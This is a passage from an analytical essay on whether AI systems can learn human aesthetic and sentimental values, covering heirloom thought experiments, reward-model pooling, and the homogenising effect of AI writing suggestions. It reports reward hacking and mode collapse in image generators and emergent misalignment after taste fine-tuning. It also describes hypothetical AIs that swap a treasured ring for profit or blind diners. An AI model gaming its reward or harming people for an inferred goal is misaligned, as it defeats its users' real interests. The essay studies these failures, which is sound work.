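The missing variable is whether this is the ring her mother wore. Let h be 1 for that ring and 0 for any other, and let w be what this fact is worth to the owner. The swap now changes the total by £0.01 − w, so the robot keeps the ring if w is more than a penny. To use the new variable, the robot must estimate w and track where each ring has been, since it could not distinguish the rings by weighing and measuring them.

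Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point more generally. Engineers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a score and adds up the scores over time. Such a function can take history into account only if each state's description includes the relevant history. For the same reason, it has trouble representing the desire to keep a promise.

Observing the owner for longer might not reveal the mistake. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice, makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the choice's expected value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the robot's records, the swap is better by a penny, so the model predicts that the owner will accept at least half the time. If she refuses 20 such offers in a row, the best fit is β = 0, which means she chooses at random. The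 robot would treat some of her firmest decisions as noise, unless it had another explanation for them, such as a dislike of money. If the robot made the swap, her reaction might not correct its mistake either, because she might never find out.

De Font-Reaulx's formula alone doesn't explain the ring's value. The mother is dead, so the swap doesn't affect her, and if the owner never notices, it doesn't affect the owner's experiences. Any value the ring has must therefore be in r(o), which the formula leaves unexplained. People can still guess that a stranger would refuse the swap, because they know that people treasure things that belonged to those they loved. The value people place on a person is thus connected to the value they place on that person's belongings, as de Font-Reaulx's proposal requires, but the ring is not a means of bringing anything about.

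The same mistake could affect many other things:

- **Graves.** A system that recorded a grave as a plot, a stone and a maintenance cost might rebuild it on cheaper land. The family cares where the body lies.
- **Sacred sites.** A planner that recorded a hill by its height, soil and plants might offer worshippers a similar hill nearby. They care about what they believe happened on this one.
- **Original manuscripts.** A scan preserves every word of a novelist's draft and frees shelf space, so a library system might recommend pulping the paper. Readers care that the author wrote on those sheets.
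- **Pets.** Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but does not recognise the family's bond with it. They add that on a farm, some animals are both companions and food.

A rule against replacing anything with a history would cover too much, since everything in a house has a history and the owner does not treasure her mother's old phone bills. The ring is not necessarily priceless, either. Immanuel Kant, writing about people, distinguished things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, from things with a dignity, which have no equivalent. The ring fits neither category neatly, because the owner might sell it to pay for her child's operation but still refuse to accept a copy as its equivalent.

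An AI may also have to decide whether facts a person doesn't know should count. Suppose a dishonest jeweller replaced the ring with a copy years ago, and the owner has treasured the copy ever since. The robot might have to choose between protecting the ring she loves and spending her money to find the one her mother wore. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar problem about a smoker who enjoys smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should serve his actual wishes or the ones he would have if he knew the truth.

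### Pooled preferences

The robot lacks a fact about an object. A reward model often lacks facts about the people whose choices it learns from. Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two options, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers a to b:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Suppose 100 raters repeatedly compare a pretty landscape with Duchamp's *Fountain*. The 80 lay raters prefer the landscape 90% of the time, and the 20 art historians prefer *Fountain* 90% of the time. The pooled preference for the landscape is (80 × 90% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 74%. Rearranging the formula gives a gap between the two scores of ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26), or about 1.05.

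The gap of 1.05 matches neither group's preferences. The lay raters alone would have produced a gap of 2.2 in favour of the landscape, and the historians alone a gap of 2.2 in favour of *Fountain*. A hundred people who each chose the landscape 74% of the time would also have produced a gap of 1.05. The score also leaves out the raters' reasons. Perhaps the lay raters found the landscape restful, while the historians were thinking of how *Fountain* changed what artists could exhibit. Without those reasons, the reward model has little basis for scoring a work that is neither pretty nor original.

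Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that when the formula pools choices made in different hidden contexts, it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare every pair equally often, an option's Borda count depends on its average win rate against the others.

As a result, adding other works to the comparisons can reverse the ranking. Suppose the developers add four lesser readymades, ordinary objects that other artists exhibited as art. Everyone prefers *Fountain* to each of them 90% of the time. Lay raters choose the landscape over each of the four 90% of the time, while historians choose the readymade 90% of the time. The landscape still wins 74% of its comparisons, but *Fountain* now wins (26% + 4 × 90%) ÷ 5 = 77%. The reward model would therefore score *Fountain*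 higher, although nobody has changed their mind about either work.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range for *Fountain* would show developers that people disagree about it, but not why the historians liked it. In their experiments, this method detected that a set of chatbot preferences combined two aims, being helpful and refusing harmful requests.

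The preference data behind real aesthetic scores has similar gaps. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, about 60% of the images used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor came from an English-language photography contest. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of those ratings. The predictor estimates how much people said they liked an image. Its creator trained it on average scores, which hide disagreement among raters. The researchers who collected the contest photographs had found that the ones raters disagreed about tended to be unconventional.

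Some developers discard disagreement before training begins. *Position* reports that the makers of HPSv3 used only pairs of images for which rater agreement passed a 95% confidence threshold. A pair that split raters 74 to 26 would probably not have qualified, so the model would have learned nothing from the dispute over *Fountain*. An image-model developer quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) similarly complains that merging two users' tastes produces a preference too weak to please either.

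### Training a model to raise the score

Suppose a developer trains an image generator to raise its score from the first reward model, the one with a gap of 1.05. If nothing else constrains the training, the generator scores highest by producing only landscapes, although 26% of the choices favoured *Fountain*. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that unrestricted training to maximise the expected score leads to this kind of narrowing even if the score has no flaws. The minority's choice would therefore disappear even if the reward model recorded the pooled votes perfectly.

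Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original generator. With a penalty of strength β, the best compromise is to multiply each image's original probability by e^(score ÷ β) and rescale. If the generator originally produced the two kinds of image equally often, β = 1 would give 74% landscapes, the same share as in the votes, and β = 0.5 would give 89%. With β = 0.1, only about one image in 35,000 would resemble *Fountain*.

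Experiments have shown both the narrowing and the benefit of a penalty. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) trained generators to raise their LAION aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as requests. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. The paper attributed this to deficiencies in the score, which is compatible with the later proof because a flawed score can make the narrowing worse. *PRDP* (2024) used the same aesthetic predictor, which receives the image but not the request. A training method without a penalty eventually produced similar images for every animal, while one with a penalty raised the aesthetic score and still produced the right animals.

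Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, using several scores as rewards. When they used HPS, a score based on human preferences, the images became vivid and oversaturated. Under every score, the generator produced deformed tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies. Combining scores helped only partly.

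To find out whether the scores penalised such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed version. The HPS score was higher for the clean image in 53% of pairs, and the LAION aesthetic score in 42%, which is below chance. A detector that the researchers designed for these faults picked the clean image in 80%. Training the generator on HPS alone raised its realism on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetic rating from 0.38 to 0.61. Adding the detector to the training raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic rating to 0.55.

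Training on an aesthetic score can also make a generator worse at following requests. *Position* tested DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained partly on HPS. The researchers rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for unconventional qualities, such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's image for the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its image for the original did. DanceFlux scored 0.61 on requests for happy faces and 0.27 on requests for angry ones, where a higher score means a better match. The version of Flux it came from scored about 0.5 on both. A user who asked DanceFlux for an image like Munch's *The Scream* might well get a calmer face than she wanted.

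Reward models can give pictures higher scores for features that have little to do with quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that attractive faces distort these scores and the generator rankings based on them. Training a generator on such scores would reward it for making everyone good-looking.

Newer methods reduce the loss of variety. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that increased the variety of images by 13% to 18% without lowering their quality. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a correction for biases in the reward model and a test of 3,200 requests that measures the loss of variety. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), researchers optimised the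 random noise from which a generator starts each image. Over 800 training steps, they preserved nearly all of the original variety and improved image quality.

Developers can therefore often control the risk of collapse, at least in runs of this length. But none of these methods gives the reward model the historians' reasons, so a generator that keeps its variety, for example by producing many different pretty landscapes, may still move away from whatever the score undervalues.

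### Learning reasons and concepts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are too thin to represent what people value, because a preference records only that one option is better than another. They want AI systems to learn evaluative concepts, including thick ones, and they model a decision in three stages. First, a separate procedure for each concept evaluates the options. Next, the person weighs these evaluations, and may leave some options unranked if she cannot compare them. Finally, she chooses an action.

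One procedure would assess the ring's price and another its connection with the owner's mother, so the system would have a record of why the owner refused the swap. For *Fountain*, one procedure would assess novelty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the novelty of a research paper to argue that concepts like novelty are not simply observable features of a thing.

One difficulty is that the reasons people give for a preference may not be what produced it. Cutting's students preferred pictures that he had shown them more often, and hardly any would have given that as a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reasons may not always cause actions, but reply that reasons can still justify them. This is a good reply if the system should act in ways that people would endorse on reflection, but it helps less if the system only has to predict what people will choose.

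*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a related proposal by Edelman and colleagues, who want systems to learn a justification along with each value. Without justifications, a system might adopt preferences that come from addiction or manipulation. Justifications could also help a system discount preferences caused by exposure, since few people would defend their preference for a picture once they learned that it came from having seen the picture four times.

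Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an AI system should follow the norms of its role rather than try to satisfy preferences directly. A good household assistant does not exchange its employer's belongings without asking, whatever it has inferred about gold. This norm would protect the ring even if the robot did not know why it mattered. It would help less if the owner had told the robot to clear out the attic and use its judgement, or for a sacred site, where there may be no single person to ask.

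Anthropologists have long studied what things mean to people. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) recommends their method of thick description, which records an action together with its social meaning. A thin description of a wink records only the eyelid's movement, so it cannot distinguish a wink from a twitch or a parody of a wink. Clifford Geertz applied the method to cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were visibly outmatched. A system that inferred values from these bets might conclude that the men misjudged the birds or enjoyed losing money, whereas Geertz concluded that they were showing loyalty and saving face.

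Schmer-Galunder contrasts "thick alignment", which would take account of such meanings, with "thin alignment", which optimises measures of behaviour without their context. But the fieldwork behind a thick description usually takes one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical here. *Culture in the Code* also calls for giving affected communities more authority to interpret their own values. Li warns that the communities would then have to do the work of stating those values, and that the ones with the fewest resources for it could end up with the worst-aligned systems.

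Schmer-Galunder and de Font-Reaulx disagree about what there is to learn. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts about a person, which a system could in principle infer completely. Schmer-Galunder holds that values emerge through social practice and are not there to extract. If that is right, there may not yet be a correct answer to how much people value a new kind of object, because the answer depends on what they go on to do with it. This would limit any system's ability to extend people's judgements to new art. It matters less for the ring, since people settled their attitude to heirlooms long ago.

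Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, distinguish weak from strong alignment by what a system understands. A weakly aligned system behaves acceptably in common situations without understanding the values at stake. For example, it could protect privacy by following a list of data it must not disclose. Strong alignment requires a system to understand the values, reason about people's intentions, and represent the effects of actions. Khamassi and colleagues think a complex value such as dignity needs strong alignment, because nobody can list everything that might violate it.

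A list would protect the ring if the owner remembered to include it, but it wouldn't protect things she forgot or never thought a robot might replace. To recognise those, the robot would need something like the three abilities that Khamassi and colleagues describe.

Researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three correctly answered three questions that mentioned dignity, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. The chatbots also received four scenarios in which a value was at stake but not mentioned. Of the 12 results, nine were failures, two were mixed and one was a success. Today's models are far more capable and may well do better, and seven prompts are too few to measure an ability. But the comparison is useful because it separates being able to define a value from noticing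 when it applies.

### What models already know from text

The robot with the ring is much closer to the imagined observer than to any current language model. People have written many novels, letters and wills about heirlooms, and a current model given a description of the swap, including whose ring it was, would almost certainly advise against it. Models trained on human text may therefore seem to have solved the problem already.

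This is partly right, because nobody needs to explain to such a model why people keep their mothers' rings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models as a source of evaluative concepts. But general knowledge about heirlooms does not identify the heirlooms in a particular house. Perhaps nobody wrote down that this ring belonged to the owner's mother. A robot with the general knowledge could at least work out that an old ring is worth asking about.

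A system may also fail to act on what it knows. A robot might contain a language model that can explain heirlooms perfectly and a purchasing program that ranks outcomes by weight, metal, shape and money. Unless the language model's output changes that ranking or blocks the purchase, the robot will still make the swap.

*Position* found a similar separation in reward models. The researchers showed several models two images and a request for unconventional qualities, and checked whether each model scored the better-fitting image higher. CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text, were right 91% and 97% of the time. The reward models HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, which developers built by training a CLIP model and a BLIP model on human preferences, were right 57% and 76% of the time. The newer HPSv3 was right only 38% of the time.

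The reward models may still have detected which image fitted the request but scored the other one higher because it was prettier, so these results do not prove that preference training erased what the models had learned about matching images to text. Either way, a generator trained on those scores would learn to favour the prettier image. The loss is not inevitable, since PickScore, another reward model based on CLIP, was right 85% of the time. Google's Nano Banana generator also followed requests for angry and fearful faces well.

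Even strong alignment, as Khamassi and colleagues define it, would not guarantee good behaviour. They accept that a system could understand human values, intentions and consequences and still act against those values because it ranked its priorities differently. A thief choosing what to hold for ransom would benefit just as much from understanding why people treasure a ring.

Asking a model what it thinks of heirlooms is a weak test of whether it would protect one. A better test would give the model control of a simulated household that includes an heirloom ring, mention the ring's history once in an old letter, and offer the model a small profit for swapping the ring, without hinting that sentiment was involved. Researchers could vary the profit and remove the letter in some trials to find out whether the ring's history affected the model's choice.

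## Whether an intelligent system needs human taste

A machine could be intelligent and still see nothing special in the Mona Lisa. The painting's admirers have human bodies and senses, and many grew up hearing that it was a masterpiece. A machine could lack all of this and still prove theorems, design bridges and run a hospital better than any of them. If so, its failure to see why the painting is great shows only that it is not human. Tests on art would then measure how closely a machine resembles people, and a low score would be no evidence against its intelligence.

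### The seagull test for flight

French, whose rating games were meant to expose machines that had not lived a human life, made this objection himself. He told a parable about a Nordic island whose inhabitants know of only one flying animal, the seagull. Two philosophers try to define flight. Moving through the air is not enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Nor is staying up for a long time, because smoke and balloons do, or having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up on a definition and agree on a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks a machine, and they may run any experiment they like. If they can never work out which screen shows the seagull, they will certify that the machine flies.

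If a machine fails, the philosophers draw no conclusion, since it might fly in some other way. But helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses would all fail, and perhaps so would seagulls from another island. The test detects only flight as Nordic seagulls practise it, and French thought the Turing test likewise detects only intelligence as humans practise it. He also complained that the Turing test has no intermediate grades, although people ordinarily think dogs are more intelligent than sparrows, and sparrows more intelligent than spiders. He suggested discussing general intelligence instead in terms of abilities such as categorising, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings.

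The parable gives a reason not to call a machine unintelligent merely because it does not mind kitsch or has never come across the relevant facts. That reason is weak if the machine has read thousands of arguments about kitsch and seen thousands of examples, but still cannot pick out the kitsch in a gift shop. Such a machine has failed to learn a concept from plentiful evidence, which counts against its intelligence by French's own list of abilities.

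### Turing's remark about sonnets

In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. When *The Times* asked Alan Turing to comment, he said he saw no reason why machines should not eventually compete with people in every intellectual field, including writing sonnets. He added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

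The remark was probably half a joke, but it raises the real difficulty that people judge a machine's poems by standards that developed among people. Arielli takes the idea further and imagines machines that create new kinds of beauty, too complex for human audiences, to satisfy goals of their own. These machines might have to simplify their work for people, much as a chess program can play below its full strength against a weak opponent.

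Machines could give one another's sonnets high scores without appreciating them. Two scoring programs trained on the same data would probably agree about most poems, even if neither appreciated anything. Better evidence of appreciation would be something like a tradition, in which machines wrote new poems in response to earlier ones, gave reasons for preferring some of them, and changed their judgements as the tradition developed. As outsiders to that tradition, people might then have the same trouble learning the machines' concepts that a machine has learning "kitsch".

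### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the objection a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Better planning would help it make more paper clips without leading it to question whether they were worth making.

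An intelligent system might become an expert on art without valuing any of it. If it needed money for a goal unrelated to art, it could forecast auction prices, write persuasive catalogue essays and buy the work of painters whom critics were about to discover. It would predict, explain and extend people's judgements without sharing them.

Some philosophers reject the thesis for moral goals, because they think a fully rational being would recognise what is right and act on it. This objection is weaker for taste. Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, but that beauty exists only for human beings, who are animals as well as rational. A follower of Kant could therefore expect a perfectly rational machine to object to murder without finding any beauty in a painting by Vermeer.

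The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Developers train current models on human writing and on people's choices, so these models may well end up with preferences closer to human ones than the paper-clip maker's. That similarity would come from their training, not from their intelligence alone.

### Two complaints about a machine without taste

Someone who objects to a machine without human taste may mean that it is less capable than a person, or that it will act against what people care about. The seagull parable and the orthogonality thesis largely rebut the first objection, since a machine can design bridges just as well without appreciating Vermeer.

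The same arguments make the complaint about behaviour more serious. If taste came automatically with intelligence, developers with a robot that swaps its owner's ring for a copy could wait for a more intelligent one. But a more intelligent robot might just get better at making such swaps if the orthogonality thesis is right. Anyone who uses these arguments to defend the machine's intelligence therefore gives up one reason to expect it to leave treasured things alone.

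A machine could still protect things it does not value, as a conscientious removal worker takes care of an ugly vase because it matters to the customer. The machine would have to know what people treasure and have a goal that gave this weight. Knowing what people treasure is an ability, so the objection about ability still applies in a narrower form. A machine that cannot tell what people treasure may be highly intelligent and still be bad at looking after their things.

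### The alien critic

An alien more intelligent than any person might study the world's great paintings and find them all dull. Sprevak (2006), answering a question of this kind on the website AskPhilosophers, points out that such disagreement alone would not show that artistic value lacks objectivity. A defender of its objectivity could reply that the alien is mistaken, or that it would appreciate the paintings if it truly understood them. Either reply needs support beyond the fact that the alien disagrees.

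Someone could test the alien's understanding by asking how *View of Delft* would change if the nearest buildings were in sunlight, or which of two unfamiliar pictures Vermeer's admirers would prefer and why. Bad answers would be evidence of misunderstanding that didn't depend on the alien's boredom. If the alien answered as well as the best critics and was still bored, a defender could deny that it truly understood only by making appreciation part of the definition of understanding. People often understand things they don't enjoy, as when a piano teacher knows exactly why a sonata is good but doesn't want to hear it again.

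Whether the alien is mistaken depends on what it claims. If it says that *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* had no influence on later painters, it is wrong about history. If it says only that the painting gives it no pleasure, neither Hume nor Kant offers much reason to call it mistaken. Hume traced agreement in taste to the common structure of human minds, and Kant demanded agreement only from beings with the right faculties. Someone who thinks that beauty is independent of every mind could still say that the alien has missed it, but would have to take seriously that the alien might be right and people wrong.

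A third possibility is that taste is local, so that a painting is great only within a tradition, just as a chess move is brilliant only given the rules and aims of chess. An alien that called the move a blunder would be wrong, but an alien with no interest in chess would not be missing a fact. This seems the most plausible account of artistic value, because much of that value lies in what a work achieved within a human tradition. It fits the beauty of a sunset less well, because a sunset belongs to no tradition, though people's enjoyment of it may depend on having human eyes.

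In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell warns against assuming that very different minds would share human tastes. Covers of old science-fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a beautiful woman, as if monsters and human readers would find the same women attractive. AI systems may also differ from people in unexpected ways. Helliwell cites a finding that an image-recognition system relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. If shown many landscapes that people love, such a system might infer that people like green when they actually like trees. A system with a different threshold for boredom might produce almost the same picture again and again.

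The alien is bored, but it may know exactly what people like. The system's mistake about trees is a different problem, because a system that offers people plain green canvases has misunderstood what they like. More data or better training could correct that mistake without giving the system any taste of its own.

### Whether people should want full agreement

Even if developers could build a machine that completely shared people's taste, it might not be a good idea. In the interview, Helliwell says she opposes full alignment on aesthetic value mainly because people's taste changes. Many of van Gogh's contemporaries disliked his paintings, and the 1913 premiere of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* famously outraged its audience. A machine that gave those audiences exactly what they already liked would have produced neither the paintings nor the ballet. Helliwell compares such a machine to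 a sycophantic chatbot, which tells users what they want to hear.

Machines might also produce qualities that nobody has yet learned to value. Helliwell's tentative example is the weirdness of AI images with extra fingers and misplaced features. Some artists found these images interesting because no human painter would have made those mistakes.

Helliwell's argument supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls the moderate value alignment thesis. As she explains it, AI should align with some human values, but not with every human preference at all times. It is also not enough for AI to align with people only where the two would otherwise clash. One reason not to align AI with every preference is that people are often poor judges of what is good for them. For instance, most people would like a lot more money, but a machine that gave it to all of them might do great harm. Art adds to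 this case because its history contains so many well-documented changes of mind.

One of the interviewers suggested that *The Rite of Spring* may not have required new values. Audiences already wanted beautiful or striking music, and Stravinsky may have shown them a new kind. If so, a machine fully aligned with those deeper values could have written it. Helliwell replied that a machine that learns values from people's behaviour could not discover a value that nobody yet acts on.

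This is a good reply if the machine observes only how audiences in 1913 react to dissonance. But people also get tired of the familiar, seek out surprises and are later grateful to artists they once booed. A machine could learn from this behaviour that people want their taste to be challenged. Challenging it would then serve one of their values, so part of the dispute is about whether "full alignment" means matching people's present preferences or everything they care about.

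Van Gogh is also an unrepresentative example. People remember him because his reputation recovered, but audiences have probably gone on disliking most of the works they disliked at first. If one rejected painting in a thousand were a neglected masterpiece, a machine that departed from people's taste at random would produce 999 failures for every success. To do better, even a machine meant to agree with people less would need to understand very well what they already like, why they like it and what they might learn to like.

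Arielli sees dangers both in following average human taste and in going beyond it. A machine that relies on average judgements, such as that a sunset is more beautiful than a dustbin, is likely to produce kitsch, which pleases at first but soon becomes dull. A machine that went beyond average preferences might write music as harmonically complex as Schoenberg's or a novel as dense as James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, and only a few trained people could enjoy such works. Arielli suggests letting listeners adjust the music's complexity or giving them opportunities to learn to appreciate it.

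*Position* also argues for letting users adjust or switch off a model's preference for conventional beauty. It reports that the reward model HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, whereas AI-generated images in a popular style can score between 10 and 15. To the objection that models need such preferences for safety, the paper responds that developers should block images that incite violence or target people, but that gloom doesn't make an image dangerous, and that grief, decay and horror have a long history in art.

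Another objection is that a default that pleases most people is practical. Such a default does little harm if users can override it by asking. *Position* replies that a model can please the majority and still follow unusual requests, and its results support this. Images by Google's Nano Banana generator scored about 12.1 on HPSv3 for ordinary captions. When the researchers asked for unconventional versions and scored the results against the ordinary captions, the average fell to 2.7, as expected if the images really were unconventional. DanceFlux's average fell only from 13.9 to 12.8. Nano Banana's images also matched the requested content more closely, so its lower scores do not seem to come from ignoring the captions.

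### Where aesthetic and moral value meet

Giving a machine freedom in matters of taste is safe only if the effects stay within art. Helliwell's thought experiment starts with restaurants that serve meals in total darkness so that diners pay more attention to flavour. An AI system learns that people value this experience and makes it last by permanently damaging their eyesight. The idea is creative, and the victims might even experience the world in a new way, but it is still monstrous.

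One response is to let machines depart from people's taste but not from their morals. This rule works better if it distinguishes depicting harm from doing it, because moral discomfort is part of what readers admire in some works. Helliwell mentions Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator abuses a child. A machine that avoided everything morally disturbing could not write such a book. With the distinction, the rule would allow the novel and forbid the blinding.

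Taste may be harder to separate from morals when training a model. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly in many other situations. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff noticed that models with this problem tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music, and tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes could cause misalignment. Woodruff trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on harmless conversations in which the assistant answered open questions about taste by naming things most people dislike. Afterwards, 15.9% of the model's answers on a standard set of test questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect, and the results were similar for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

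This is awkward for anyone who wants a machine with unconventional taste and conventional morals, but there are several possible explanations. One reader commenting on Woodruff's post suggested that the examples might have taught the model to play an edgy character who enjoys flouting norms. If so, a model that confessed to the same tastes with some embarrassment might behave better. Another reader reported that training on different harmless material also caused misalignment, so the effect may not be specific to taste. Whatever the explanation, developers who want more adventurous art could train a model to produce it on request without training it to profess strange tastes of its own.

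### Whose taste a machine would share

People do not share a single taste that a machine could match. Arielli notes that one person may find a photograph beautiful while another finds it kitsch, partly because people use taste to distinguish themselves from other social groups. A machine would therefore need information about who finds something kitsch. Developers could instead tailor a model to each user, but Arielli worries that people would then see only what they already like. Art would also lose some of its role as something people share and argue about.

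Differences between cultures create a similar problem. Vision-language models have tended to interpret Western art better than Chinese art, and a Western default can also affect what people produce. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a test of this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused and could accept them by pressing a key.

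The model's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for favourite food and Christmas for favourite festival. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw in a typical task, compared with 19% for Americans. Suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues found that the suggestions made the Indians' essays more like the Americans', and not only in their choice of topics. With the model's help, Indian participants also described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might.

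Both groups finished faster with AI, by about 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4% for Americans. The evidence for this second difference is weak because the gap of 4.1 percentage points is smaller than its uncertainty. The researchers repeatedly resampled their data and found standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8 points for the two rates, so the uncertainty in the difference is about √(4.2² + 4.8²), or 6.4 points.

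In a preliminary check, the model gave Indian suggestions once the preceding text mentioned something Indian, but otherwise gave Western ones, so it did not lack information about India. A system may therefore be able to extend a culture's judgements when told which culture is relevant, but still push people towards another culture's judgements when it isn't told. The experiment used a 2024 model and people who take online studies in English, so newer models could have different defaults, and the effect on other writers could differ.

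### Whether AI help makes people's work more alike

Writers who share a culture may also write more alike when they use the same model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes several studies that found this. Padmakumar and He found that when people wrote argumentative essays with a language model's help, the essays varied less from one author to another. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to come up with ideas also produced more similar ideas, although each person felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

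An invented example shows how every story can improve while the collection gets worse. Ten writers each have a different idea, and readers would rate each of the resulting stories 5 out of 10. If a model gives all ten writers the same better idea, readers would rate each story 7, but the collection would contain one idea instead of ten.

Readers who rate one story at a time cannot detect this loss of variety, because originality depends on what other people have written. A story's prose may be just as enjoyable when many other stories resemble it, but the story has less artistic value if its idea has become common. Each writer still has a good reason to accept the model's idea, because refusing it would make their own story worse and barely increase the variety of stories overall.

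Researchers usually measure such changes by having software convert each text into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. In the Indian and American experiment, each list had 3,072 numbers, and the 24 Indians who wrote without AI formed 276 pairs on each of four topics, or 1,104 comparisons. Even without AI, the Indians' essays were very slightly more similar to one another than the Americans' were, so a fair test has to compare each group with its own level of similarity without AI. A similarity score also mixes subject with style, and it doesn't measure whether the lost variety was worth keeping.

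How people use AI seems to affect how varied their ideas are. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment on mathematics and one on writing, with 562 participants in total. In the writing experiment, people answered argumentative and creative prompts with no AI, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. AI help improved the essays, and people with two specialised assistants produced a wider range of ideas than people with one general assistant. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites a review that similarly concluded that language models can reduce or increase the diversity of a group's ideas, depending on how people deploy them.

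In most of these experiments, a person writes with occasional help from AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI may instead do most of the work, with a person contributing at one stage. It also cites research in which collections of human writing were much more varied than collections of model output, so the loss of variety could be greater when people contribute less.

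Changes in what people write can also affect what later models learn. Arielli describes the worry that developers will train new models on the output of old ones, a practice critics call "AI cannibalism", and that each generation's output will be less varied than the last. People's taste may converge too, as they see more of what the models produce.

A machine could appear to share human taste because it had changed that taste. Suppose a model predicts that everyone's favourite food is pizza, and is right about 20 people in 100. It also suggests pizza whenever anyone writes about food, and after a few years pizza is the favourite of 50 people in 100. The model's accuracy has risen from 20% to 50% although it has learned nothing about anyone. Researchers could look for this effect by testing the model on people who had never used it, if they could still find enough of them.
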